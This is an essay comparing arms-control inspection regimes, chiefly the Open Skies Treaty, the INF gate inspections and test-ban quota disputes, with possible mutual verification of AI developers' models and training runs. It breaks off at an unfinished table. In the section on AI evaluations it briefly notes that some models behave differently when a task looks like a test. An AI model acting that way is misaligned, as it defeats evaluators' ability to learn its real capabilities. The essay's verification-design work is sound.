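# Reciprocal inspection regimes as models for mutual verification between AI developers

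## What reciprocal inspection is and where Open Skies came from

Reciprocal inspection is an arrangement in which rivals each accept inspection in return for the right to inspect the others. Two states might both be safer if neither massed troops on the border, or if each could confirm that the other's military exercise was only an exercise. Each would agree to a rule or a warning system if it could check, for instance by inspection, that the other kept to it. When neither can check, each plans for the worst, and its preparations alarm the other. Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position. A developer might hold back a risky system, or report its dangers early, if it could confirm that its competitors were doing the same.

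The main historical case is the Treaty on Open Skies of 1992, under which members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Article III, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), gives each state the right to conduct flights and obliges it to accept them. It also gives any two members the right to the same number of flights over each other. The state conducting a flight is called the observing party, and the state being overflown is the observed party. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) describes a flight in August 2017 in which a Russian military jet passed low over Washington, near the White House and the Pentagon, taking photographs in airspace that had been mostly closed since September 2001. The treaty permitted this flight and gave the United States the same right to photograph Russia.

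Under reciprocal inspection, each state must admit inspectors from its rival. States can instead give the job to an outside body, as they do with the International Atomic Energy Agency for civilian nuclear material. They can also rely on national technical means, the arms controllers' term for a state's own satellites and other remote intelligence systems, which work without the other side's help.

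### Showing and checking

Inspections can serve two purposes. Verification means checking whether a country is meeting a specific obligation. If a treaty limits the number of tanks, for example, inspectors count them to see whether the country is within the limit. Confidence-building means showing that nothing alarming is under way, and it doesn't require a limit. A government that photographs its neighbour's border region and finds the barracks quiet can be somewhat reassured. If it finds columns of armour instead, it has urgent reason to ask for an explanation, but it hasn't found a treaty violation.

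The Open Skies treaty was meant mainly to build confidence among its members. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which houses the treaty's commission at its Vienna headquarters, published an essay for the treaty's twentieth anniversary in 2012. The essay, *Open Skies*, describes the treaty as "not a classic arms control instrument", since it neither cuts arsenals nor limits what armies may do. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, from the same years, did set limits.

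The two jobs overlap, though. The preamble also mentions monitoring compliance with "existing or future arms control agreements", and the conventional forces treaty was an obvious candidate because its members had not managed to give it an aerial inspection scheme of its own. Open Skies photographs could therefore help to verify compliance with another treaty. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, written in 2000 for members of the US Congress, quotes a statement from the Senate's 1992 hearing that the flights could establish the presence of major forces "but not the detailed composition". That is enough to notice an army gathering, but not to certify that a state owns no more than a fixed number of tanks.

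The two jobs also require different amounts of coverage. Flights over part of a country will probably spot some of an invasion force because it is large, but a single forbidden item could be anywhere the aircraft did not fly.

### From Geneva to Helsinki

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the idea on 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet, British and French leaders. Disarmament agreements "without adequate reciprocal inspection increase the dangers of war", Eisenhower said in his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955). He admitted that American scientists knew of no inspection method that could make certain that nuclear weapons had been eliminated. So he proposed a smaller step that could start at once, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other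 photograph their territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The aim was to rule out a great surprise attack. Arms reductions could follow to the extent that the inspection system had proved itself.

The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, the US State Department's record of the session, traces the plan to a panel of advisers that met at Quantico in June and called for free overflights and mutual inspection of military installations. Eisenhower's circle kept it secret from the British, the French and most of the American delegation. At the session, the French premier, Edgar Faure, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, both praised it. Eden also proposed a more modest scheme for joint inspection teams in a strip on either side of the line dividing Europe. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, was courteous and suggested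 passing everything to the foreign ministers.

Bulganin wrote in September with a long list of questions. Eisenhower replied that he was encouraged and hoped they could agree on the plan, "not as a cure-all" (Eisenhower, 1955, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*). But the Soviet government rejected the plan at the foreign ministers' meeting, as Eisenhower reminded them in a later letter. According to the Office of the Historian, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was continuing an established policy of rejecting international inspections in any form.

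Moscow's stated objection was that the flights would legalise espionage. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) adds that the Soviet leadership thought the United States had more to gain. The Soviet leadership was probably right. There were no observation satellites yet, and the United States knew little about forces deep inside the Soviet Union, so Eisenhower badly needed the information the flights would provide. In any proposal for reciprocal inspection, however fairly worded, equal rights to inspect are worth more to the side that knows less, and the side with more secrets gives up more by granting them.

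President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal on 12 May 1989, in a speech to graduating students in Texas. Both superpowers had satellites by then, and the flights were to work by "complementing satellites", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal*. Bush said that Soviet willingness to accept the flights would itself "reveal their commitment to change". He also took up a suggestion from the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, to include all the members of NATO and of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance.

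Talks opened in Ottawa in February 1990. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington initially wanted an agreement between the two alliances, with each bloc flying over the other. The East European governments did not want to depend on Soviet technology for their information, and they were interested in flying over Soviet territory themselves. The Soviet Union tried to close large areas of its territory, citing national security. It accepted full coverage only after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, and it attached a condition about whose aircraft would make the flights. With the Warsaw Pact gone, the negotiators agreed on a treaty among individual states.

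Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 signatories, and the OSCE counts 26. The treaty did not enter into force until 1 January 2002 because Russia and Belarus took most of a decade to ratify it. By October 2019, members had flown about 1,500 observation flights. OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 members, nearly all of them European. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Belarus, Russia's partner in the treaty, says on Belarus.by that it still takes part in the commission's meetings.

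### Why states with satellites joined

Most observers in 1992 thought the flights would add little to what the United States and Russia already knew about each other, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some senators doubted that the information would justify the cost of the aircraft. The Senate suggested that the United States fly less often than the treaty allowed.

One reason to join anyway was that satellites had reduced the secrecy a country would give up. Analysts saw little risk in letting Russian aircraft fly over American bases when Russian satellites could already collect more detailed information. By 1989, even without a treaty, the Soviet Union had lost some of the secrecy that Khrushchev had protected in 1955. But satellites can't be the whole explanation, because American satellites were also passing over the Soviet Union in 1990, when its negotiators still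 wanted large areas closed. Their shift in 1991 seems to have come more from a change in politics than from having less to hide.

Washington also got images it could show to others. Satellite intelligence is highly classified, and the United States cannot always share it with allies, as Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty* points out. An Open Skies image comes from a sensor that every member could buy, and the observed party has access to the same data, so two governments that disagree about what happened at a base can at least look at the same photograph. Fixed orbits and cloud also restrict what satellites can record, whereas an aircraft's crew can choose its route and fly below the cloud, as Ian Davis of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

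Supporters also claim that the routine cooperation itself builds trust. The Helsinki Commission's *An Assessment of the Open Skies Treaty* cites the work of arranging air traffic control, inspecting each other's planes and carrying the host country's staff on board. The claim is plausible but hard to measure, and years of this cooperation did not keep either of the two largest members in the treaty.

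The benefit to smaller states is much clearer. Most members had no observation satellites. The chief American negotiator, John Hawes, told the Senate that for most of them the treaty would be the "first opportunity they have had to acquire this kind of hard information". They could look at whatever worried them without waiting for a larger ally to decide what to share. Most did not need an aircraft. The OSCE describes nine countries, including Canada and Belgium, that share a single pod of cameras and sensors and move it between their national aircraft. The United States benefited indirectly, since a European country that can check a rumour is less likely to stumble into a crisis that draws in the United States.

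Even so, interest was fading by 2012. Several members had stopped using their right to fly and only accepted flights by others. Budgets were tight, and satellite imagery was improving fast.

### What there is to inspect in AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. In training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text, code or images through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training shapes how the model answers, which tasks it can carry out and which requests it refuses. Engineers can learn only a limited amount about what the model will do by reading its weights. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

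An inspector has to specify which version of a model to examine, because one training run can leave many. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and some date from before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests. A developer may also use a stronger version internally than the one it sells.

Compute means the chips and processing used to train or run models. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. Of everything involved in making a model, compute is most like an air base, because a satellite can photograph the building, its power lines and its cooling plant, but the images cannot show what the chips are calculating.

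People mostly have to try a model to find out what it can do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers who worry about cyberattacks might give the model a practice network with known flaws and record how far it breaks in. If it gets in, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the testers may have given it poor tools and unclear instructions. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, much as soldiers might if they knew an inspection aircraft was overhead.

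A developer or government would most obviously want to check whether a rival's new model has dangerous capabilities, such as attacking computer systems without human help or guiding a novice towards making a pathogen. This is similar in spirit to Open Skies, because early warning of a capability is useful even if no rule forbids it.

Safeguards are more a matter for verification. A safeguard is a measure to prevent a model's misuse, such as training it to refuse certain requests or putting a filter in front of it. If a developer has promised one, an inspector can try to get around it, but must also confirm that the tested version is the one in use.

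An undeclared training run is harder than either. Suppose several developers have agreed not to train models above a certain size without telling the others. The inspector then has to show that no such run is going on in any data centre the rival owns or rents. Open Skies is less helpful here because its cameras worked on armies, which are bulky and spend much of their time outdoors, while a forbidden training run can look from outside like any other heavy computing job.

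The parties may also be less evenly matched. Under Open Skies, a government without satellites could still offer others flights over its territory. A government with no leading AI developer within its borders may have just as much reason to worry but nothing comparable to open to inspection.

Anyone who sets up inspections between AI developers will have to settle much the same questions as the Open Skies negotiators in Ottawa and Helsinki. These include who may inspect whom and how often, what inspectors may see, how an inspection runs from first notice to signed report, who receives the findings, and how the rules will be updated as the technology changes. There must also be procedures for a party that refuses an inspection or withdraws from the agreement. Open Skies members carried out the inspections themselves, but AI companies could bring in a third party or leave inspections to their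 governments. AI developers also face a problem that the negotiators did not have in 1992. An armoured division photographed one day would still be a single division nearby the next, but within a day of an inspection, an AI model can be running in a second data centre as an altered copy that no inspector has tested.

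## Who may inspect whom, and how often

Article III of the Open Skies treaty sets two annual quotas for each member state. The passive quota is the number of observation flights the state must accept, and the active quota is the number it may conduct. A state's active quota can't exceed its passive quota, so a state that wants to observe others more often has to let others observe it more often too.

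An annex to the Open Skies Treaty sets the passive quotas, the number of observation flights a party must accept. The Government of Canada's text of the treaty lists 42 flights for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 each for Germany and Canada, 7 for Norway and 2 for Portugal. The quotas correspond only loosely to country size, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021). For example, Canada is about as large as the United States but has the same quota as Italy.

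Active quotas change from year to year. Members ask for flights over the countries that interest them, and the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the members' body in Vienna, distributes the flights for the next calendar year. According to Hartwig Spitzer's *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018), an informal working group under a German chair usually negotiates the distribution in early October, and every member has to agree to the result. If talks about one state's flights last more than three weeks, that state keeps the previous year's distribution. This fallback did not help in the autumn of 2017, when Georgia rejected any package that included a Russian flight over Georgia, and there were no regular flights in 2018.

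Any two members have the right to the same number of flights over each other, but neither has to claim them all. In the treaty's first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus. Russia and Belarus received only four over the United States, and spread another 22 over Canada and Western Europe, from Norway to Turkey. No other member had a flight over the United States that year, so it had to expect only four, although its passive quota obliged it to accept up to 42.

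### The cap, transfers and groups

With nothing but quotas, one worried neighbour could use up all the flights a state has to accept. Article III therefore limits the flights that one member may make over another to half of its own active quota or half of the other's passive quota, whichever is less. Halves round up. Some examples, using the largest active quota each party could hold:

| Observing party | Observed party | Half of own active quota | Half of the other's passive quota | Most flights in a year |
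|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (42) | Russia and Belarus (42) | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| United States (42) | Germany (12) | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Germany (12) | Russia and Belarus (42) | 6 | 21 | 6 |
| Norway (7) | Russia and Belarus (42) | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| Russia and Belarus (42) | Portugal (2) | 21 | 1 | 1 |

On these figures, the cap in both directions is always half the smaller party's quota. The treaty defines a state's total active quota as the sum of the flights it holds in a given year, which would make the cap tighter, but the negotiators seem to have worked from the ceiling. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus and shared a ninth, over Ukraine, with Canada. Under the treaty's definition, its cap would have been half of nine, rounded up to five, which is fewer than the eight it received over Russia and Belarus.

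A state can transfer some or all of its active quota to other members if the country they will fly over agrees. Several states can also share one flight, which counts once against the host's passive quota but against the active quota of every state that takes part. Sharing saves money and reduces the number of flights the host receives, but it leaves the observers with fewer flights to make later. Ukraine took part in three shared flights over Russia in 2017, led by the United States, Canada and Sweden.

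Members can also form groups, which may keep separate passive quotas and trade active flights among themselves. In return, countries outside such a group may concentrate their flights on one of its members. They can make up to half as many again as their quota over that member, rounded up. If France and Germany formed such a group and Russia held three flights over each, Russia could make up to five over Germany, provided it made only one over France.

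Russia and Belarus chose to share quotas under the Treaty on Open Skies. According to *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* by Alexander Graef, an arms control researcher, the treaty effectively treated them as one party. Belarus could use Russian aircraft, and another state could fly over either country, or both, and have it count as one flight.

An AI arrangement would need a rule of this kind for two laboratories under the same owner, or for a developer and the cloud company that runs its training. Counting them as two parties would give one owner two sets of inspection rights, but counting them as one would let rivals use every inspection on the half that interests them.

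### All territory is open

The quotas would be much less useful if the host could choose what its visitors saw. Under Article VI, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on Open Skies*, the observing party may plan a flight to observe any point on the host's territory, even in airspace the host has marked as hazardous. If the route crosses a firing range, the host can stop the firing or propose another time, height or route, but its changes may not put any place out of view. However, aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from a non-member country's border.

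Territory means land, islands and territorial waters. US territory covers all fifty states, the District of Columbia and US islands in the Pacific and Caribbean, according to an American article-by-article analysis of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

The Open Skies rule that all territory must be open to observation was uncomfortable for both large powers. In 2020 American officials were complaining that Russia photographed critical infrastructure in the United States. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied, in *Treaty on Open Skies: Questions and Answers* (2020), that Washington had insisted on opening all territory. The ministry wrote that the Americans had been thinking of the Soviet Union, "forgetting about the principle of reciprocity".

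A single flight covers only part of a large country because the treaty limits how far an aircraft may fly from each airfield. The limit is 4,900 kilometres from Washington's Dulles airport, for example, and 1,200 from either of two German airfields. Inspectors can therefore choose any base but can't reach nearly all of them in one flight, so the host has to assume that any base could be next.

The rule also depends on members agreeing whose territory is being inspected. After annexing Crimea in 2014, Russia offered other members flights over the peninsula as part of missions in Russia. Spitzer writes that they refused because none of them recognised Crimea as Russian.

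For AI developers, the equivalent of open territory would be letting inspectors choose any model, including those a company uses only internally. This would probably matter more than the number of tests. Thirty tests of models the host picked could all miss the one that worries its rivals. Inspectors with only three free choices might miss it too, but the host would have to keep every model in a state it was willing to show.

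### How equal rights worked out

In practice, Open Skies flights were distributed very unevenly. Almost a third went over Russia and Belarus, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021). This was mainly because NATO members had agreed, at American initiative, not to fly over one another. After joining the alliance, Hungary and Romania had to end their own 1991 open skies agreement. The NATO agreement left most Western governments with only Russia, Belarus and a few countries outside NATO, such as Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, to fly over.

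Even when every pair of parties follows the rule of equal numbers, one party can end up hosting more inspections than the others. Suppose each of five parties may inspect each of the others three times a year, but four of them are allies and agree not to inspect one another. Each ally then conducts three inspections and accepts three, all with the outsider, while the outsider conducts twelve and accepts twelve. The outsider hosts four times as many inspections as any ally, although the numbers are equal within every pair.

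Russia was roughly in the outsider's position. By Spitzer's count, it flew 42 missions over 28 NATO states in 2017, and Russia and Belarus normally accept 42 a year in return. The Russian ministry complained in 2020 that the country had hosted more than 500 missions and had to keep 13 airfields ready for almost weekly visits, plus 28 more as alternates. The complaint about the burden was fair, although Russia's own 42 flights were more than any other member made.

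The United States made more flights over Russia than Russia made over the United States. In 2017, the United States made 16 flights over Russia and Belarus, and Russia made seven over the United States. The Russian ministry put the usual ratio at about two to one, while the State Department put it at nearly three to one, a figure the Congressional Research Service repeats.

The cap of 21 flights did not hold back either the United States or Russia. Russia had a whole alliance to watch, so it used only 12% of its flights on the United States, while American crews flew almost exclusively over Russia. Even so, the United States never used half of its 42 flights, according to data that Graef and Moritz Kütt compiled for 2002 to 2019. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty* reports that, in their data, about 94% of all flights were over European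 countries, including Russia. In 2009 the United States made 13 flights, 12 over Russia and one over Ukraine. According to Spitzer, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg made no flights of their own and joined for the sake of the cooperation.

The number of flights is a poor measure of who benefited. A flight over Russia's western border region was very useful to Estonia but of little use to a government with its own satellites. Russia gave up the chance to match American flights one for one because it preferred to observe Europe.

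### How many inspections are enough

The Open Skies negotiators could not have calculated that 42 flights were right and 30 too few. An earlier negotiation failed partly over a similar number. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes it in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests,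 the kind that required inspectors.

A simple example shows how much difference four more inspections would make. Suppose a country has 60 sites, one of which hides a violation. Inspectors choose sites at random, never visit the same one twice in a year, and always recognise a violation when they see it. Three inspections a year would have a 5% chance (3 in 60) of finding the violation, and seven would have about a 12% chance. Inspectors would need 30 inspections for an even chance.

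The odds of detection depend heavily on the assumptions. If five of the 60 sites hide violations, three inspections will catch at least one of them 23% of the time, and seven will do so 47% of the time. If there is a single violation but other intelligence has narrowed the search to ten sites, three inspections will find it 30% of the time and seven will find it 70% of the time. The inspectors of 1963 would presumably have visited places where seismometers had detected suspicious events, so the number of visits they needed depended on how good the seismology was.

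The number of inspections needed also depends on the penalty for cheating. If a government keeps whatever it gains by cheating even when it is caught, a 5% chance of detection would require a penalty of more than 20 times the gain to make cheating a loss on average. With a 12% chance, about nine times the gain would be enough. Seven inspections with a severe penalty might therefore deter cheating better than 20 with a mild one.

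This arithmetic cannot determine how large a risk of missing something a government should accept. According to Daley's summary, Nancy Gallagher, who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that this is a political judgement. Instruments' detection limits and false alarm rates rule out some answers, and politicians decide what counts as adequate within the range that remains.

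One dispute Daley takes from this history concerned cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. The effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on geology, construction and any other traces the digging would leave. Opponents of a test ban picked the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any remaining possibility of it was enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be to carry out and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not determine either side's standard of proof.

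Gallagher's argument seems right, and the example of 60 sites illustrates it fairly. If a single hidden violation could ruin a government, it has good reason to reject both three inspections a year (5% of the sites) and seven (12%). But if it would take many violations over several years to change the balance of power, seven inspections a year may be plenty, and perhaps even three would be enough.

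Daley expects the same quarrel over limits on the computing power used to train AI models. Negotiators would have to settle what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability. He writes that some objections will expose real defects, while others will be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements. Agreeing on the acceptable risk before arguing about the number of inspections would help, since the number is easier to haggle over but less informative.

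### Equal access between unequal developers

Reciprocal inspection seems fair only when the parties are about the same size, and AI developers are not. For example, a large developer might have 40 models in use, including internal versions, while a small one has four.

Two developers, one with 40 models and the other with four, could agree to equal numbers of tests. If each examines four of the other's models a year, the large developer examines all of the small one's models, while the small developer examines only a tenth of the large one's. Equal test time has a similar result. With 400 hours each, the small developer can spend ten hours on each of its rival's models, and the large one can spend 100.

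Equal coverage would correct this, but the small developer would have to do most of the testing. If each had to examine half of the other's models, the large developer would test two and the small one would test 20. A company with a handful of evaluation staff may not manage that. It could end up accepting inspections without conducting any, as some Open Skies members did with flights.

Under the treaty's own rules, if the passive quotas were 40 and 4, to match the number of models, the cap would allow each developer to inspect the other twice. That would protect the small company from too many inspections but leave 95% of the large company's models unexamined. The gap would close only if many small developers inspected different models and pooled their results. Ten of them, with two inspections each, could cover half of the large company's models. The smaller European states covered Russia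 in more or less this way.

However, basing quotas on the number of models would encourage developers to manipulate the count. A developer can release a dozen minor variants of one model in a month, or merge several into one, whereas Norway can't change the size of its territory before the next quota meeting. The amount of compute a developer uses is harder to manipulate and probably a better measure of size, although it is a poor guide to how dangerous any one model is.

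The danger is also likely to be concentrated in a few models. A developer's most capable model may matter more than the other 39 together, especially if it has not been released. A sensible compromise would allow every party some testing of each rival's most capable models, regardless of either company's size, and divide the remaining tests according to size. The parties would then need a way to identify those models, and each developer knows best which of its own models are the most capable.

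### What the leader gets out of it

Even a fair division of tests can put the leading developer at a disadvantage. The leader has often already built something similar to its rival's new model, so it learns little from testing it. The follower learns what the leader's newest model can do, and perhaps which line of research is worth copying. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse the mutual surveillance flights Eisenhower proposed in 1955, since the United States had more to learn from them.

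Daley considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would give each side early notice of the other's large training runs. If a big enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, that notice weakens the leader's position, so the follower would welcome it but the leader has no reason to sign. Verification can't create a common interest in restraint where there is none, so Daley does not claim that better inspection technology would help.

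But a leader that may be the follower in two years has some use for an agreement that would then work in its favour. Daley thinks both sides could want warning if they expect development to continue, if neither believes a small lead will turn into a monopoly, and if avoiding the emergency effort that a surprise would provoke is worth more to them than secrecy.

The value of reciprocal inspection to a developer depends on its chance of falling behind. Suppose a developer gains three times as much from being warned while behind as it loses by giving a warning while ahead. Joining is then worthwhile if its chance of falling behind is above one in four. If the gain and loss are equal, the chance must be above one in two, and few leaders will think their rivals that likely to overtake them. A developer that is confident of its lead will refuse in either case, so a follower has reason to show how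 close it is.

The more advanced party may also join for reasons largely unrelated to what it learns. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States valued Open Skies mainly for the principle of transparency and its standing among its allies, while Russia, which had weaker satellites, cared more about the data. A leading AI company might accept tests that tell it almost nothing new if its government or largest customers would otherwise stop trusting it.

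## Limits on what inspectors can see

Open Skies inspectors may fly over any point in a member's territory, but Article IV of the treaty restricts what they can record there. The text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library allows an observation aircraft to carry only four kinds of sensor. Each has a limit on its ground resolution, which is the smallest distance between two objects at which the sensor can tell them apart. A smaller distance means a sharper image, so the table gives the smallest distance allowed for each sensor.

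| Sensor | Best resolution allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 cm | One panoramic camera, one pointing straight down and one angled to each side |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | |
| Infrared scanner, which records heat | 50 cm | One device |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | One unit, looking to one side at a time, over a strip up to 25 km wide |

An analyst can usually tell a tank from a truck in optical images with a resolution of 30 centimetres. Radar images with a resolution of three metres show much less, but radar works at night and through cloud.

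Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members. A technically advanced state therefore can't bring a secret camera, and the host can work out what its visitors could see. By 2018 the permitted camera resolution only matched that of the best commercial satellites, according to BITS (2018), a security research centre in Berlin. *Open Skies Treaty* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017) describes the permitted images as less detailed than those available commercially. Even so, Russia's request in 2016 to use digital cameras led to a dispute.

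Other rules restrict when and how the crew can look. Covers that can be removed only from outside the aircraft must block the sensors while it travels to and from the host country. The crew may not collect or record electronic signals, except as needed to fly the aircraft and run the permitted sensors. Intercepted radar and radio signals could show how a country's air defences work, which a photograph of the antennas would not. Unless the host agrees, the route may not circle a point or cross the same place twice, so the crew gets one look at each site and can't wait to see what happens there.

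The treaty also protects inspectors from poor equipment. A host may insist on supplying the aircraft, but must then normally fit it with all four kinds of sensor at the full permitted capability. The radar's resolution may be as coarse as six metres, slightly short of the five metres permitted on the same measure.

### How height sets the resolution

A camera sees less detail from higher up, so an aircraft can keep to the 30-centimetre limit by staying high enough. Before a type of aircraft enters service, the state that owns it flies one over a calibration target, a set of black and white bars of different widths on the ground. The narrowest bars that still look separate in the photograph give the camera's resolution at that height. Experts from other member states may take part.

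The members' commission in Vienna adopted a formula in June 1992, under Annex D of the treaty, to turn this measurement into a minimum height. The Dutch government's treaty series prints it in English in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het open luchtruim, met bijlagen* (2002):

Minimum height = average of H × (30 ÷ L) × (0.4 ÷ K)^0.45

H is the aircraft's height in metres on one pass over the target, L is the resolution in centimetres it achieved on that pass, and K measures the contrast between the black and white bars in the image. The average covers at least five passes.

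Suppose a camera resolves 20 centimetres from 1,000 metres, and the contrast is exactly the agreed 0.4, so the last term equals one. The minimum height is 1,000 × 30 ÷ 20, or 1,500 metres. A camera that resolved 15 centimetres from the same height would have to fly at least 2,000 metres up.

The contrast term corrects for the test target's high contrast. Black and white bars are easier to tell apart than a green vehicle and the grass around it, so a camera tested on the bars seems sharper than it would be in use. If the white bars are five times as bright as the black ones in the image, K is about 0.67 and the last term is about 0.79, which lowers the minimum height in the first example from 1,500 metres to about 1,190.

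Hills make the picture less sharp than the limit allows. Under the Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994), the crew adds the minimum height to the height of the highest ground on each leg of the route. If that ground is 800 metres above sea level, the aircraft in the first example must fly that leg at 2,300 metres. Over a valley floor at 200 metres, the aircraft is 2,100 metres above the ground, and its camera resolves only 42 centimetres. The decision also corrects for air temperature and pressure, and allows an error of up to five centimetres when air traffic rules force the crew to use a standard altitude.

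A better lens therefore can't give inspectors a sharper picture than the limit allows, but it can show them more ground at once. The commission's specification for aircraft supplied by a host, also in Tractatenblad, requires a panoramic camera that achieves a resolution of 30 centimetres from 8,000 metres or higher. Its field of view must be at least 93 degrees, which covers a strip about 17 kilometres wide over flat land. The specification also requires a set of smaller cameras for heights between 1,000 and 2,600 metres. Their combined view of 70 degrees covers a strip only 1.4 kilometres wide from the lowest height, but they can work beneath cloud that would block the panoramic camera's view.

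Limiting the detail that film can record is a good way to restrict what inspectors see, because both sides can check the limit. The host must provide a calibration target near the airfield, and either side can ask for the aircraft to fly over it. The host also doesn't have to trust inspectors to ignore fine detail, because the film never records it.

### Watching the factory gate

The Open Skies camera rules blur everything equally, whereas the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 limited which objects inspectors could examine. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.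 Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could examine only vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile, so most of the traffic passed unopened.

The Votkinsk factory also made missiles that the treaty allowed, and Moscow did not want Americans studying those. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes how the negotiators dealt with this. In the early 1980s, the United States had proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and radar. The United States then proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of a permitted one. American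 officials accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

Gate inspection works for missiles because they are large. A model's weights fit on a storage device small enough to carry in a bag, so guards at the door of a data centre could not use size to decide what to search.

Training a leading model does require a great deal of computing, though, so a size rule could apply to training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A university laboratory would be exempt, as small vehicles were from inspection at Votkinsk.

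### Why proof is dangerous to give

Coe and Vaynman use the INF negotiations to support their explanation of why arms control is rare. A state could prove that it was not building forbidden weapons by letting its rival look everywhere, but the rival would also learn the state's weaknesses. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating without endangering the inspected state. If no level of inspection can do both, the states will not reach a deal that depends on inspection.

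Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat on an agreement without inspectors if

(p + d × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in one period, and d is the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for staying honest, G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the programme.

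Suppose p is 10%, S is 100, G is 400 and k is 5. Cheating is then worth 35, and the state stays honest only if d is at least 28%. Satellites that would detect 15% of programmes fall short of that, but inspectors who would detect 50% are good enough, provided that they learn nothing else. If they also learn how to win a war or an arms race more cheaply, their own government may do better by breaking the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and refuse to let the inspectors in.

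Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to enforce any limits on armies and air forces, but the British Admiralty warned that they would reveal how low British stocks of war material had fallen. French inspectors who saw this might stop believing Britain's promise to help defend France against Germany. The same governments did limit battleships, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of large warships without inspectors.

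Iraq in the 1990s is a harsher example. Its Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the weapons without also learning about his security. The US Central Intelligence Agency had placed people in the inspection teams while the US government was trying to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger to the regime, which is strong evidence that this danger motivated Iraq's obstruction. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened, if inspections had not put the regime's security at risk. That is much harder to establish, since the United States had other reasons for wanting the regime gone.

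The trade-off can also become more or less severe without new technology. Soviet leaders accepted INF inspections partly because they had concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military strength. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals willing to try an agreement. Rivals that had expected deception then take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive inspection, while those that already had an informal understanding settle for light monitoring.

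### When civilian and military uses mix

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains this with two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors need to get closer. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If both use it widely, an inspector who gets close will see a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

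They tested the idea on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of which changed category over time. The table shows some of their findings.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
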